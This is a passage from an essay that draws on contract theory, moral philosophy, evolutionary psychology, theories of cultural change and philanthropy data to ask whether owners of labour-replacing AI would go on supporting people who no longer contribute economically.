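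Gauthier illustrates the need for the proviso with a story about masters and slaves. The masters realise they are spending a great deal on guards and whips. They offer to free the slaves and treat them better if the slaves keep serving them willingly. The slaves agree, the masters dismiss the guards, and the former slaves soon wonder why they are still serving. People don't willingly keep terms that rest on past coercion, so anyone who wants willing partners has to start fairly.

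But a master with cheap robot guards would not need willing partners. Gauthier's wording reflects this. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier says that people must have acquired what they own without taking advantage of any other person, "or, more precisely, of any other co-operator". He also argues that someone who didn't know who she was would choose the proviso. Lehning suspects that both arguments are circular. The second also gives no motive to an owner who knows who he is.

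Gauthier also thought that people who live on fair terms come to value their partners and their shared activities for their own sake. If he is right, people who first cared about others because they needed them might still care once the need is gone. But this is a psychological claim, and the bargain doesn't guarantee it. It also gives less reason for hope about people who have never had to cooperate with anyone outside a small circle.

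### Bringing in people who have nothing to offer

Several philosophers have tried to extend the bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Lawrence Becker, in which everyone buys insurance that pays for care if they become too disabled to contribute. But people who already know they are at low risk won't want to pay the same premium as everyone else. Insurance against losing one's work to AI would face the same difficulty. Most people might sign up while nobody knew who would own the machines, but the owners would see little reason to join once ownership was settled.

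Another proposal is that bargainers can protect those they care about. Suppose Bob refuses to cooperate with Jane unless she agrees not to harm his dog, Rosko. If Jane needs Bob, Rosko gains protection that he could not have negotiated himself. Ordinary people might be safe in the same way if some powerful actors cared about them and the others needed those actors. The encyclopedia cites the objection that such protection depends on whom the bargainers happen to like.

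Sugden describes a case in which mutual help doesn't require affection. In some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, workmates took up a collection whenever one of them was too ill to work. Suppose there are ten of them, one falls ill each week in turn, and the other nine give £1 each. A pound is worth three times as much to a sick man without wages as to a man in work. Over ten weeks each man gives £9 and receives £9 while he is ill, when it is worth £27 to him. A man who refuses to give gets nothing the next time he is ill.

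The group could also include two people who fall ill as often as the others but can never give anything. Each of the ten would then pay £11 over twelve weeks instead of £9, and would still get help worth £27. If the group treats anyone who won't pay for these two as a defaulter, refusing saves a member £2 but costs them far more. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a game of this kind shows a morality of mutual advantage can protect people who contribute nothing. Sugden doubts that the relationship is mutually advantageous, because nobody would have made a bargain with the two. But he thinks they could easily come to be included once the practice existed, since it is a small step from "everyone who is well should pay" to "everyone who is well should pay if they can". He quotes Hume's remark that a "general rule reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose".

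The ten men don't need the two, but they do need one another, and that is enough to enforce the rule. A small group of AI owners who depended on one another could sustain a similar rule for everyone else's benefit. They could equally well sustain a rule that left everyone else out, which would require them to give up slightly less. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes whether such a theory can protect vulnerable people from whether it guarantees them protection. An example like Vanderschraaf's shows only that it can. A single owner who needed no one's help could leave the arrangement altogether.

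### Theories on which need is irrelevant

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that mutual advantage is not justice at all. A much stronger side can dominate instead of cooperating, so the weak may have to accept terrible terms to avoid something worse. Barry thought a theory that approved of those terms had failed at the main purpose of justice. He instead defended *justice as impartiality*, which holds that rules are just if free and equal people could all reasonably accept them, whatever their bargaining power. This test applies to the rules, so a mother can still put her own children first in daily life.

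Barry took the test from T. M. Scanlon, who argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Suppose a principle lets the owners of AI keep everything it produces. Someone who would starve under it has a very strong objection. The owners' only objection to a principle that makes them feed her is that it would cost them a small part of a fortune. On Scanlon's view, her objection outweighs theirs even though she has nothing to trade. He also defends a principle of rescue, under which people must prevent something very bad if they can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice.

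These gentler contract theories also have limits. The teaching notes *Contractualism on animals (1)* conclude that animals get no basic rights under either Scanlon's version or John Rawls's, because only rational agents take part in the agreement, though Scanlon suggests that trustees might object on an animal's behalf. Unemployed people don't raise this difficulty, since they can make their own objections.

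In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that these exclusions arise because theorists confuse the question of who designs the principles with the question of whom the principles are for. They imagine the designers as capable adults who gain from cooperating, so the principles end up serving people like that. Rawls postponed the question of severe disabilities, but Nussbaum thinks no later addition can repair a theory that starts from mutual advantage. She starts instead from dignity, which entitles every person to a minimum of such things as health, safety, education and a political voice, whether or not they produce anything. Animals, in her view, have entitlements suited to their own kind of life. In a paper hosted by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), she says that contracts for mutual advantage also dominate thinking about justice between countries. A country rich in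 AI might one day need neither the workers nor the exports of a poorer one.

In a 1972 essay, Peter Singer argued, without appealing to a contract, that someone who would ruin his clothes to save a child drowning in a pond has just as much reason to save a child dying far away. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he tried to explain how people come to accept such arguments. In his account, humans evolved to help relatives and those who help them back, but they also had to defend their conduct to the rest of their group. "Because it suits me" would not persuade them, so people had to give reasons that applied to others too. Once people reason this way, it becomes hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within the tribe.

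Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. This may be too hopeful about a ruler who needs no one's agreement. People began reasoning this way because they had to justify themselves to others, and such a ruler could refuse to give any reasons.

### Would a ruler who saw what he owed do it?

A moral theory can be right about what a ruler owes people without making him want to provide it. In the earlier algebra, impartial theories specify the weight *v* he ought to give to their welfare. Whether an argument could change the weight he actually gives it is a separate question, which philosophers have debated mainly in terms of reasons.

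Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. This deliberation can correct his mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. It can also include imagining, and so realising, what an action would be like for someone else.

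In later work Williams gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and is unmoved when people tell him so. We can call him selfish or brutal and say that it would be better if he changed, but Williams thought it false to say that he has a reason to change if nothing in his motives could lead him to. The same would be true of a ruler who did not need his people and was indifferent to them. It would not be true of a ruler who cared about them even a little, or who wanted to be a fair man. He might neglect people because he had never pictured their lives, and then argument and evidence could change him a great deal.

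Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, reply that Williams has confused reasons with motives. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagines someone who has no desire to avoid future agony, even after thinking clearly about it. Parfit thinks this person clearly still has a reason to avoid it. If reasons of this kind exist, an indifferent ruler can have a reason to feed people and fail to respond to it.

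If the realists are right, the ruler would be making a mistake, but he would not necessarily correct it. Some philosophers, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that reasons must be able to move people insofar as they are rational, which leaves open how rational any particular ruler is. Parfit allowed that someone could believe he had a decisive reason and still not act on it.

Many of the Swiss students who played the role of leader took the selfish option after saying that a responsible leader would not. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima et al., 2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. The study was small, and other researchers have found differences in judgement. Still, it is hard to believe that knowing right from wrong is always enough to make people act on it.

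Even if there are moral facts, powerful actors will not necessarily treat people well. Their existing motives matter more for predicting how they will act than whether moral realism is true. Barry, who wanted justice not to depend on power, thought that most people want to be able to justify their conduct to others. He also thought that depending on others helps to form this wish, because it teaches people to see things from another person's point of view. If he is right, depending on others may help people learn to care about what they owe, even if it does not affect what they owe.

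### Feelings that outlast their purpose

Biologists explain much of human concern for strangers by the benefits of cooperation. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying unless someone jumps in to save him. The rescuer has a one in twenty chance of drowning. If the man later rescues his rescuer from the same danger, each has swapped a one in two chance of death for about one in ten. Natural selection can therefore favour helping people who are not relatives, provided they tend to help in return. Trivers argued that it did so through emotions such as sympathy, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats.

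In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber put more emphasis on how people choose partners. People avoid those who take more than their share. Someone who only pretends to be fair must keep calculating when it is safe to cheat, and sooner or later misjudges. A person who really cares about fairness makes no such mistakes, so caring about it was the safest way to gain a reputation for fairness.

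People's concern for others need not end when cooperation no longer benefits them, because a feeling can persist when it no longer serves the purpose for which it evolved. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception still feel it. Similarly, someone who pities a hungry child is not working out what the child might do for her one day.

In experiments called dictator games, one person receives some money and can give any part of it to a stranger, who has no say and usually never learns who the giver was. Christoph Engel (2011), pooling results from more than a hundred papers, found that people gave away about 28% on average. Roughly a third gave nothing. The sums were small, and the players knew that researchers would see the results, so they may have been more generous than they would be in private with a fortune.

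These feelings may also be more conditional than the contraception example suggests. Natural selection could have produced sympathy that weakens towards people who seem to have little to offer, or that weakens in people who have become too strong to need allies. The feeling would then fade roughly when the benefit did, without the person calculating anything. The short experiments on power described earlier found no clear sign of this on average, but their participants still needed other people in the rest of their lives.

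Public support for welfare probably depends partly on whether recipients seem unlucky or lazy, which favours people who lose their work to machines. *Crowding Out Culture* (Aarøe and Petersen 2014) found that Danes and Americans gave very similar answers about whether a person should get welfare once they knew whether he was lazy or unlucky. Both were much more willing to support the unlucky man. A worker replaced by AI is plainly unlucky, at least while people remember what happened. His grandchildren, who had never worked, might seem lazy.

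The evolutionary argument gives some security within one lifetime. A woman of fifty who becomes independent of everyone will not lose her capacity for pity just because it is no longer useful. She will probably go on caring about the same kinds of people as before, but the argument does not show that she cared enough to support them.

Her descendants would inherit almost the same capacity, since human genes change little over a few generations. But people learn whom to feel for from parents and teachers, and from playing, working and quarrelling with others whose goodwill they need. A great-grandson who grew up among machines and a few other wealthy families could be a loyal friend and a tender father, yet hardly think of anyone else. Whether he learned to care about more people would depend on what his society still taught, which might change as its economy did.

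## Whether a society's values follow its economy

For most of the past 10,000 years, most people accepted slavery and the rule of men, but most people today think slavery is wrong and favour equal rights for women. The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that such changes followed changes in how people got their energy. If he is right, belief in equality suits an economy that needs many educated workers, and it may fade if the economy stops needing them.

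### Three ways of getting energy

Morris compares attitudes to hierarchy and violence in three kinds of society. Real societies vary a great deal within each kind, so he describes a typical case. The figures below come from a summary of his book by IEET, a technology think tank. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
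|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | About 5,000 kcal | Up to 30,000 kcal | Over 230,000 kcal in the West by the 1970s |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 on average | 0.48 on average | 0.25 to 0.35 seems most sustainable |
| Political hierarchy | Unwelcome | Natural | Unwelcome, at least officially |
| Inequality of wealth | Unwelcome | Natural | Acceptable within limits |
| Violence | Acceptable in some disputes | Mostly for rulers | Hardly ever acceptable |

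Foragers mock or exile people who try to give orders, while peasants often told anthropologists that respect for authority was part of being a good person. In a Greek farming village in 1982, Morris saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man said she didn't have a donkey.

In Morris's account, more energy supports more people living closer together, and larger populations need new kinds of organisation. People try various arrangements and come to believe in the ones they live by. Societies whose arrangements suit their way of getting energy grow stronger, and their neighbours copy them or lose out. Farmers needed irrigation, roads and armies, and the societies that managed these best had kings and obedient peasants. Industrial societies did better when they educated people and let them work wherever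 they were most productive. Morris told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, that energy sets "the costs and benefits of any decision you make" but doesn't determine what kind of society people have.

Morris explains the widening of the British vote in the same way. Britain was doing better than its neighbours, and some people credited a parliament that represented those who paid for its policies. As more people grew rich in the nineteenth century, it seemed sensible to give them a say too, so that the country could make better use of its new wealth. On this account, sharing power benefited the country because the people who gained it were productive. AI that replaced their labour would remove that benefit. Morris himself expects that the values people hold dearest will stop being helpful "at some point fairly soon", and that people will then abandon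 them.

Karl Marx made a similar claim in 1859, when he wrote that the way people produce what they live on shapes their law, politics and ideas. The economist Alberto Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, places Morris close to orthodox Marxism, although later Marxists have tended to see the link as less strictly causal. But Morris thinks ideas spread because they make a whole society stronger. Marx and Friedrich Engels instead wrote in the 1840s that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas", because the people who control production also control how ideas spread. On their view, the owners of AI would promote beliefs that justified their ownership, even if those beliefs weakened the country.

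### How well the history fits

Evidence about what foragers and peasants believed is thin. Archaeology reveals little about values, and the foragers whom anthropologists have studied had already had contact with farmers and industrial societies. Few peasants could write, so they left few written records of their beliefs.

For modern countries, Morris uses the World Values Survey, which has used the same questions around the world since 1981. He compares people's attitudes to religion, family and authority with the share of their country's income that comes from outside farming. Less agricultural countries have less traditional values, but that share accounts for only 24% of the variation in values. Bisin points out that the pattern comes mostly from a few countries with large farming sectors. Values vary widely among industrial countries.

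A society's values could also shape its economy, since England's respect for work, saving and invention may have helped start the industrial revolution. Parents also try to pass on their own values, and Bisin cites models in which this keeps societies different even when they have the same kind of economy. An automated economy might then be compatible with many sets of values, and much would depend on what people believed before it arrived. The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* similarly notes that Norway and Russia have both prospered from fossil fuels under very different governments.

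In one of the book's four replies, the classicist Richard Seaford objects that classical Athens, a farming society with a democracy for its male citizens, is too important to treat as an exception. Pitetti (2017) reports in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that Seaford also thinks Morris takes competition and efficiency for granted because they are the ideas of today's ruling class. Morris answers that all scholarship simplifies, and that people adopt what works because they learn from experience. The historian Jonathan Spence finds Morris's picture bland, with little sense of what life in these societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood points out that Morris left out herders, and he admits it.

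In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard replies to Morris by distinguishing the values a society holds from the values people ought to hold. She believes that moral progress is real. Morris's theory could explain why peasants accepted kings without showing that they were right to. Korsgaard also treats the farming age as an aberration. If a few people's power over everyone else distorted what farmers believed, another great concentration of power might distort people's beliefs again, whether or not hierarchy was efficient.

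One of Morris's own examples shows how easily a change in behaviour can look like a change in values. As a graduate student in Kenya, he was determined not to copy the colonial anthropologists who had poorly paid local people carry their belongings. But he and his companion soon found that they couldn't look after themselves, so they hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris takes this as evidence that values fit circumstances. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, and that Morris had always lived off the labour of people in poorer countries. In terms of the earlier algebra, acting on his principles had become harder, but his concern for the women may not have changed.

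Slavery is a hard case for Morris. He argues that forced labour died out because industry could attract free workers with good wages, and because slaves bought few manufactured goods. But Britain abolished its slave trade while it was still profitable. Slave societies may have done worse in the long run, but Parliament could not have been responding to that in 1807.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that competition between societies can explain modern values. In Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015), he accepts that competition shaped the values of foragers and farmers, who lived so close to starvation that a small advantage could let one group replace another. But he argues that the industrial age has lasted less than a dozen generations, and that most people in it have been too rich for such competition to matter much. Rich people also have few children,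 which is hard to explain as an adaptation. Hanson thinks competition has strongly shaped firms, because they start and fail often. AI companies might therefore come to favour whatever treatment of people is most profitable long before a whole society did.

### Growing up secure

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel offer a more hopeful theory in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). Using World Values Survey data from 81 societies with 85% of the world's population, they argue that people who grow up taking survival for granted come to value freedom and self-expression. Such people are also more tolerant of foreigners and gay people and more supportive of equality between men and women. People who grow up insecure put more weight on order, conformity and loyalty to their own group.

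The idea began with surveys that Inglehart analysed around 1970 in six western European countries. People who prioritised order and stable prices outnumbered those who prioritised free speech and a say in government by about four to one. The gap was very large among older people but had disappeared among those born after the Second World War. By 2000 the two groups were about equal, largely because younger generations had replaced older ones. Inglehart later estimated that a society's norms can take 40 or 50 years to change after it becomes secure.

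Hanson instead reads the survey evidence as mostly the same people changing their minds as they get richer. Values shift both through generational replacement and through people changing their minds. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, which is much too fast for generational replacement alone. Inglehart's explanation was that change is slow until a new norm seems to have majority support, and then people who like to conform adopt it.

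It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond the West. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the survey's scales measure the same thing everywhere, and found that they were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that their values had moved further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries diverged from the rest.

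Values can also move back. After communism collapsed, millions of people in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union lost secure jobs, and in the 1990s most of the former communist countries in the survey moved away from self-expression values. This took about ten years, so people seem to lose these values faster than they gain them. In the United States, Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Inglehart and Pippa Norris attributed the rise of Donald Trump and similar politicians partly to stagnant incomes and insecure work. They also saw it as a reaction by older and more traditional people who felt the culture had turned against them. A secure income would not necessarily prevent such a reaction.

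### Does the finding apply to the powerful?

The World Values Survey can't show whether security makes powerful people more tolerant, because a national sample of 1,500 adults will almost never include a head of government or a billionaire. Kings and nobles had plenty to eat for thousands of years without becoming champions of equality, which seems discouraging. But they were less secure than their wealth suggests. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800, and found that about 15% were murdered. A ruler whose machines protected him from rivals might be the first to grow up, or raise children, in real safety.

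Public values could still restrain the powerful if governments had to respond to them. Inglehart and Welzel argue that governments do have to, because people who value self-expression demand democracy and eventually get it. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen tested this in *Democracy by Demand?* (2017), accounting for lasting differences between countries, and found no clear evidence that these values make a country more democratic. Even if Inglehart and Welzel are right, their mechanism depends on voters and protesters, and automated force could make protest useless.

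Tolerating people also takes much less sacrifice than supporting them. Someone can be happy for strangers to marry whomever they like and still be unwilling to pay taxes to feed them. In Britain and the United States, acceptance of gay people increased greatly in the same decades that governments cut top tax rates. Inglehart thought the new values may have contributed to rising inequality, since arguments about culture drew attention away from arguments about income.

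### Security without usefulness

People replaced by AI might have a secure income but no work. Inglehart and Welzel's theory doesn't clearly predict how their values would change, because it holds that both security and work shape values. They argue that office and professional jobs make people use their own judgement, and that people then expect to make their own choices elsewhere. Factory work, which was more regimented, did less to encourage self-expression.

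Qatar is the nearest thing to a test. The World Values Survey found in 2010 that people in Qatar were far more traditional than Swedes and put less weight on self-expression, although Qatar was the richer country. Values may simply not have had time to change, since Qatar grew rich within living memory, and religion and the lack of elections surely matter too. In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), Michael Ross argues that oil wealth keeps women out of paid work. It holds back the export factories that elsewhere gave many women their first paid jobs, and government payments reduce families' need for a second income. Women who don't work outside the home have fewer chances to organise, so attitudes to them change slowly. Other researchers give more weight to older family customs. If Ross is right, income that doesn't depend on work can preserve a hierarchy for a long time.

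### Concern that depends on safety

Inglehart and Welzel study whether people tolerate others. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell ask the more basic question of who counts morally. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they try to explain why many people now think they owe something to foreigners, severely disabled people and animals, who may have nothing to give in return.

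Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution left humans with moral feelings that respond to conditions. Where people face raids, infectious disease and fierce competition for food, they do better by trusting only their own group. Where institutions keep the peace and there is enough for everyone, people can safely ask whether they have good reasons for excluding anyone. Buchanan and Powell therefore compare inclusive morality to a luxury good. People can lose it when conditions worsen, or when someone persuades them that conditions have worsened. Nazi propaganda, for example, made a defenceless minority seem dangerous by portraying Jews as parasites and carriers of disease.

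Experiments have given mixed evidence that fear of disease makes people hostile to outsiders, and the theory is hard to test because safety, wealth and good institutions usually arrive together. But it raises the possibility that a rich, well-defended ruler who faces few real threats might still see millions of people with no economic role as parasites living at his expense, or as a mob that might one day seize his property.

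### A society that needs few people

| Theory | Attitudes that would change | In whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Belief in equality | Whole societies, as the less successful lose or copy | About two centuries in the industrial age, perhaps less if rivals grew very fast |
| Marx | Beliefs about who deserves an income | Owners, and then the people they persuade | No fixed time, but after ownership changes |
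| Inglehart and Welzel | Tolerance and the wish for a say | The public, for better or worse depending on its security | Gains over 40 or 50 years, losses in ten or less |
| Buchanan and Powell | Who counts morally | Anyone who feels safe or threatened | Gains over generations, losses within a few years |

Morris's theory leaves open which values would replace belief in equality. Farming societies needed hierarchy to organise human labour, but an automated society would have little human labour to organise. Equality would give a society less of a competitive advantage than before, but monarchy wouldn't necessarily give it one either. Countries that spent heavily on people who produced nothing might fall behind their competitors, but only if the expense was large enough to slow them down.

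In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested to Morris that once people are no longer needed for production, the future might look more like Saudi Arabia or Russia, where an army can secure the country's wealth without keeping the population happy. He asked why machines would keep trading peacefully with people who wanted resources and contributed nothing. Morris answered that violence has declined because most people now lose more than they gain from it. He expected this to continue, though he allowed that he might be too optimistic. But he also said that early rulers suppressed violence for the same reason as Olson's stationary bandit, which was to protect the production they taxed. A ruler whose machines did the producing would no longer have that reason. Morris's answer also covers only violence, and a ruler can let people go hungry without attacking anyone.

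Hanson applies the theories to an economy of brain emulations, software copies of human minds that work for wages. He expects wages to fall to subsistence and competition to become intense. The attitudes that came with wealth would then reverse. Emulations could run very fast, so many generations of selection could pass in a short time. His reasoning suggests that if AI replaced human workers instead, owners would keep the attitudes of the rich, while people without wages or support would return to those of poor farmers, including respect for authority.

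In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), Inglehart expected AI to replace even highly educated professionals and to send most of the gains to a very small group at the top. He thought the resulting insecurity would push the majority towards intolerance and strong leaders, unless governments redistributed the gains. He hoped the majority would see its common interest and vote for redistribution, so his forecast depends on people still having votes that count.

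The theories differ most clearly in what they predict for two countries that automate but treat their people differently. Suppose that one guarantees every adult a comfortable income for fifty years, and the other pays barely enough to live on and stops paying troublemakers. Inglehart and Welzel would expect the first public to become more tolerant than the second, at least if security makes people tolerant even when they don't work. Morris would expect the difference to last only if neither country gained much of an advantage over the other. Buchanan and Powell would ask whether leaders in either country were teaching people to fear one another. The owners would be equally rich in both countries, so their security could not explain why one group paid generously and the other did not. To explain that, Marx would look at how much each group had to fear from its people, and Bisin would look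 at what the owners' parents had taught them.

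## How little generosity would be enough if output were vast

If AI made the economy large enough, its owners might be able to support everyone else even if they cared about them only slightly. Scott Alexander argued this in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, around New Year 2026). He was answering well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that anyone who wasn't rich by the time AI replaced workers would join a "permanent underclass". Alexander thought a few oligarchs were unlikely to end up with everything, and expected other people to be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander joked that if Amodei came to own galaxies and kept the pledge, a poor person might get a moon.

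After readers objected, Alexander gave the numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, as it might if people settled the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects future owners to redistribute enough.

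### Checking the sums

If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. But most people live on wages, and whether 1% of owners' wealth could replace those wages depends on whether owners give it once or every year. Suppose the world produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60, and all its wealth is worth 500. If output and wealth both grew a hundredfold, 1% of wealth would be 500. If owners gave that once and people invested it at 5%, it would bring in 25 a year, less than half of their lost wages. If owners gave it every year, it would replace those wages eight times over. Replacing all the lost wages would take 0.6% of yearly output.

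The 2% figure for charity is about right. Americans gave $617 billion in 2025 (Fortune, *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025*, 2026), in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. But much of that money goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and only part of it reaches poor people. The 25% figure is a worse guide to what owners would give freely, because most of it pays for pensions and health care for people who vote, many of whom paid taxes towards these benefits while they worked.

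Foreign aid goes to people who have no vote in the countries that pay for it, and it came to 0.26% of donors' income in 2025. Whether the same share could replace today's wages depends heavily on how much output grows. It would replace less than half of them after hundredfold growth, but thousands of times their total after millionfold growth.

### A fixed sum or a fixed share

Growth helps people only if owners give more as they get richer. Once people's work brings him nothing, the ruler in the earlier spending model maximises 100 − *g* + 5 ln *g*. He gives 5 however rich he is, because each extra unit of wealth is worth the same to him.

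Another ruler gets less out of each extra unit the more he has. With wealth *B*, he maximises

ln(*B* − *g*) + 0.05 ln *g*

Giving one more unit lowers his utility by 1/(*B* − *g*) and raises it by 0.05/*g*. He stops when the two are equal, so *g* is 0.05/1.05 of *B*, or about 4.8%.

Suppose each ruler controls everything his country produces in a year, and people need 60 to replace their wages:

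| Growth | Yearly output | Share needed to replace wages | First ruler gives | Second ruler gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 5 | 4.8 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 6% | 5 | 48 |
| Hundredfold | 10,000 | 0.6% | 5 | 476 |
| Millionfold | 100 million | 0.00006% | 5 | 4.8 million |

The second ruler fully replaces people's wages once output has grown about thirteenfold, while the first never does. They start out giving almost the same amount and both value people's welfare as a multiple of ln *g*, but they differ in their appetite for wealth. If the second ruler's appetite levelled off even faster, he would give away a rising share.

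For an owner like the second ruler, Alexander is right that weak concern is enough. After hundredfold growth, a weight of 0.006 rather than 0.05 would be enough to replace everyone's wages. But no amount of growth helps if the weight is zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes this point about machines in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He is answering people who conclude that a superintelligent AI would leave us our share of the Sun's light because Earth receives less than a billionth of it. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send it to you. He can easily afford to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

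Yudkowsky isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good, and human owners are more likely than an AI to feel something for other people. Most of the rich Dutch households in the letter experiment made a small effort for a stranger. But the comparison still shows that a general willingness to give isn't enough, because owners who gave away a tenth of their wealth could spend that whole tenth on cathedrals, telescopes and rare animals.

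### What the very rich give

At the incomes observed so far, giving looks more like a fixed share of income than a fixed sum. Americans have given close to 2% of national income since the 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled after inflation. Foreign aid also stayed near a third of one percent of national income through decades of growth. Many donors decide how much to give as a percentage of their income, as people do when they tithe.

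The law largely determines what share of their assets private foundations in the United States pay out. In 2024, the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion in assets paid out a median of 5.1%, just above the required 5%, according to *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), written for an institute that campaigns for higher payouts. The largest foundation, the Lilly Endowment, paid out only 3% that year, although new weight-loss drugs were making its assets grow fast. In 2025 it reached 5% for the first time since 2009.

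The richest Americans' wealth has grown faster than their giving. By 2025, the 400 richest had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.6% of their wealth, down from 5% a year earlier, according to a Forbes ranking reprinted by Graphic Online. Their total giving had grown by about 11% in a year, while their wealth had grown by 22%. Mark (2026) reports in *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* that their fortunes rose by another $1.4 trillion over the following year. That increase is more than four times the lifetime giving of the 400 people on the 2025 list.

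These figures don't show that giving stops growing with wealth. Very wealthy Americans gave $107 billion in 2025, up 43% since 2022 (Randall, 2026, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*). Forbes doesn't count money still held in donors' foundations, and many people give late in life or after death. The estate of Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years after he died. If the share of wealth that donors give falls during a stock market boom, it may recover once they catch up, but a family that has just lost its income needs help sooner than that.

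Giving also varies widely around the average. George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*), and MacKenzie Scott 46% of hers (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, has given 0.06%, and of the twelve richest Americans only Warren Buffett had passed 10% by early 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*). Two fifths of the 400 had given less than 1%. Giving money away makes people less rich, so lists of the richest tend to leave out the most generous.

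If owners passed on 0.06% of output every year, people would get a tenth of their lost wages after hundredfold growth and a thousand times their lost wages after millionfold growth. In Alexander's millionfold scenario, even Musk's record of giving would be good enough, if the money went to ordinary people. In his hundredfold scenario, whether people got enough would depend on who the owners were.

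### Land doesn't multiply

Yudkowsky doubts that wealth alone ends poverty. In *Universal Basic Income and Poverty* (2024), he points out that people are about a hundred times more productive than when most of them farmed, yet some still work sixty-hour weeks for bosses who abuse them. He imagines a country called Anoxistan, where everyone has a huge flat, good food and plenty of clothes, but the air is unbreathable and oxygen is expensive. Its poorer citizens take shallow breaths so that their children can have more. They own far more than a hunter-gatherer but are still poor, because they are short of one thing they can't live without.

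Land could become as scarce in an AI economy as oxygen is in Anoxistan. Suppose a tenth of what people spend today pays for land, under their homes or in the price of their food, and the price of land rises as fast as output. After hundredfold growth, what an average person buys now would cost 0.9 + (0.1 × 100) = 10.9 times today's income. Owners would have to hand over almost 11% of output to keep everyone as well off as now, rather than the 1% that would be enough if land prices hadn't risen. After millionfold growth they would still have to hand over about 10%, because the price of land would have risen a millionfold too.

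That assumption is harsh. If most of the growth took place in space, land prices on Earth might not rise as fast as output, and people could use less land by living in taller buildings and eating food from indoor farms. People who already own a house or a farm would also be protected as long as they kept it. Tenants would be at greater risk. Yudkowsky expects that if everyone in San Francisco received a basic income, rents there would rise by about the same amount.

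Generosity also costs more when it requires scarce land. An owner could send a family a hundred pairs of shoes and hardly notice the expense. But if he lets the family stay on a field where he wants a power station, he loses what the power station would have earned, and that amount grows with the economy. Highland tenants were in this position once their landlords could earn more from sheep than from them.

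Yudkowsky's friends reply that growth has ended most of what people once called poverty. They have a good case, since most of humanity lived in extreme poverty two centuries ago and only about one person in ten does now. But most people escaped because their work became more valuable, and few because someone richer gave them money, so their escape is poor evidence about a world in which work is worth nothing. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't understand why poverty persists, so he can't say whether it would still persist after a much larger increase in wealth.

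### Owners who always want more

*The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Buffett telling a reporter in 2010, "I've never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip." Fowler means this as a criticism, but it is also the best reason to expect very rich people to give more as they get richer, since they lose nothing by giving away money they have no use for.

Some people can always find a use for more wealth. An owner who wants to settle other planets, live for ever or run larger and larger computers may value the last billion as much as the first. He would behave like the first ruler in the table, whose gift never grows. Few people have such plans today, but hardly anyone could carry them out, and Yudkowsky warns that we can't infer much from someone's modest ambitions if he has never had the chance to pursue vast ones.

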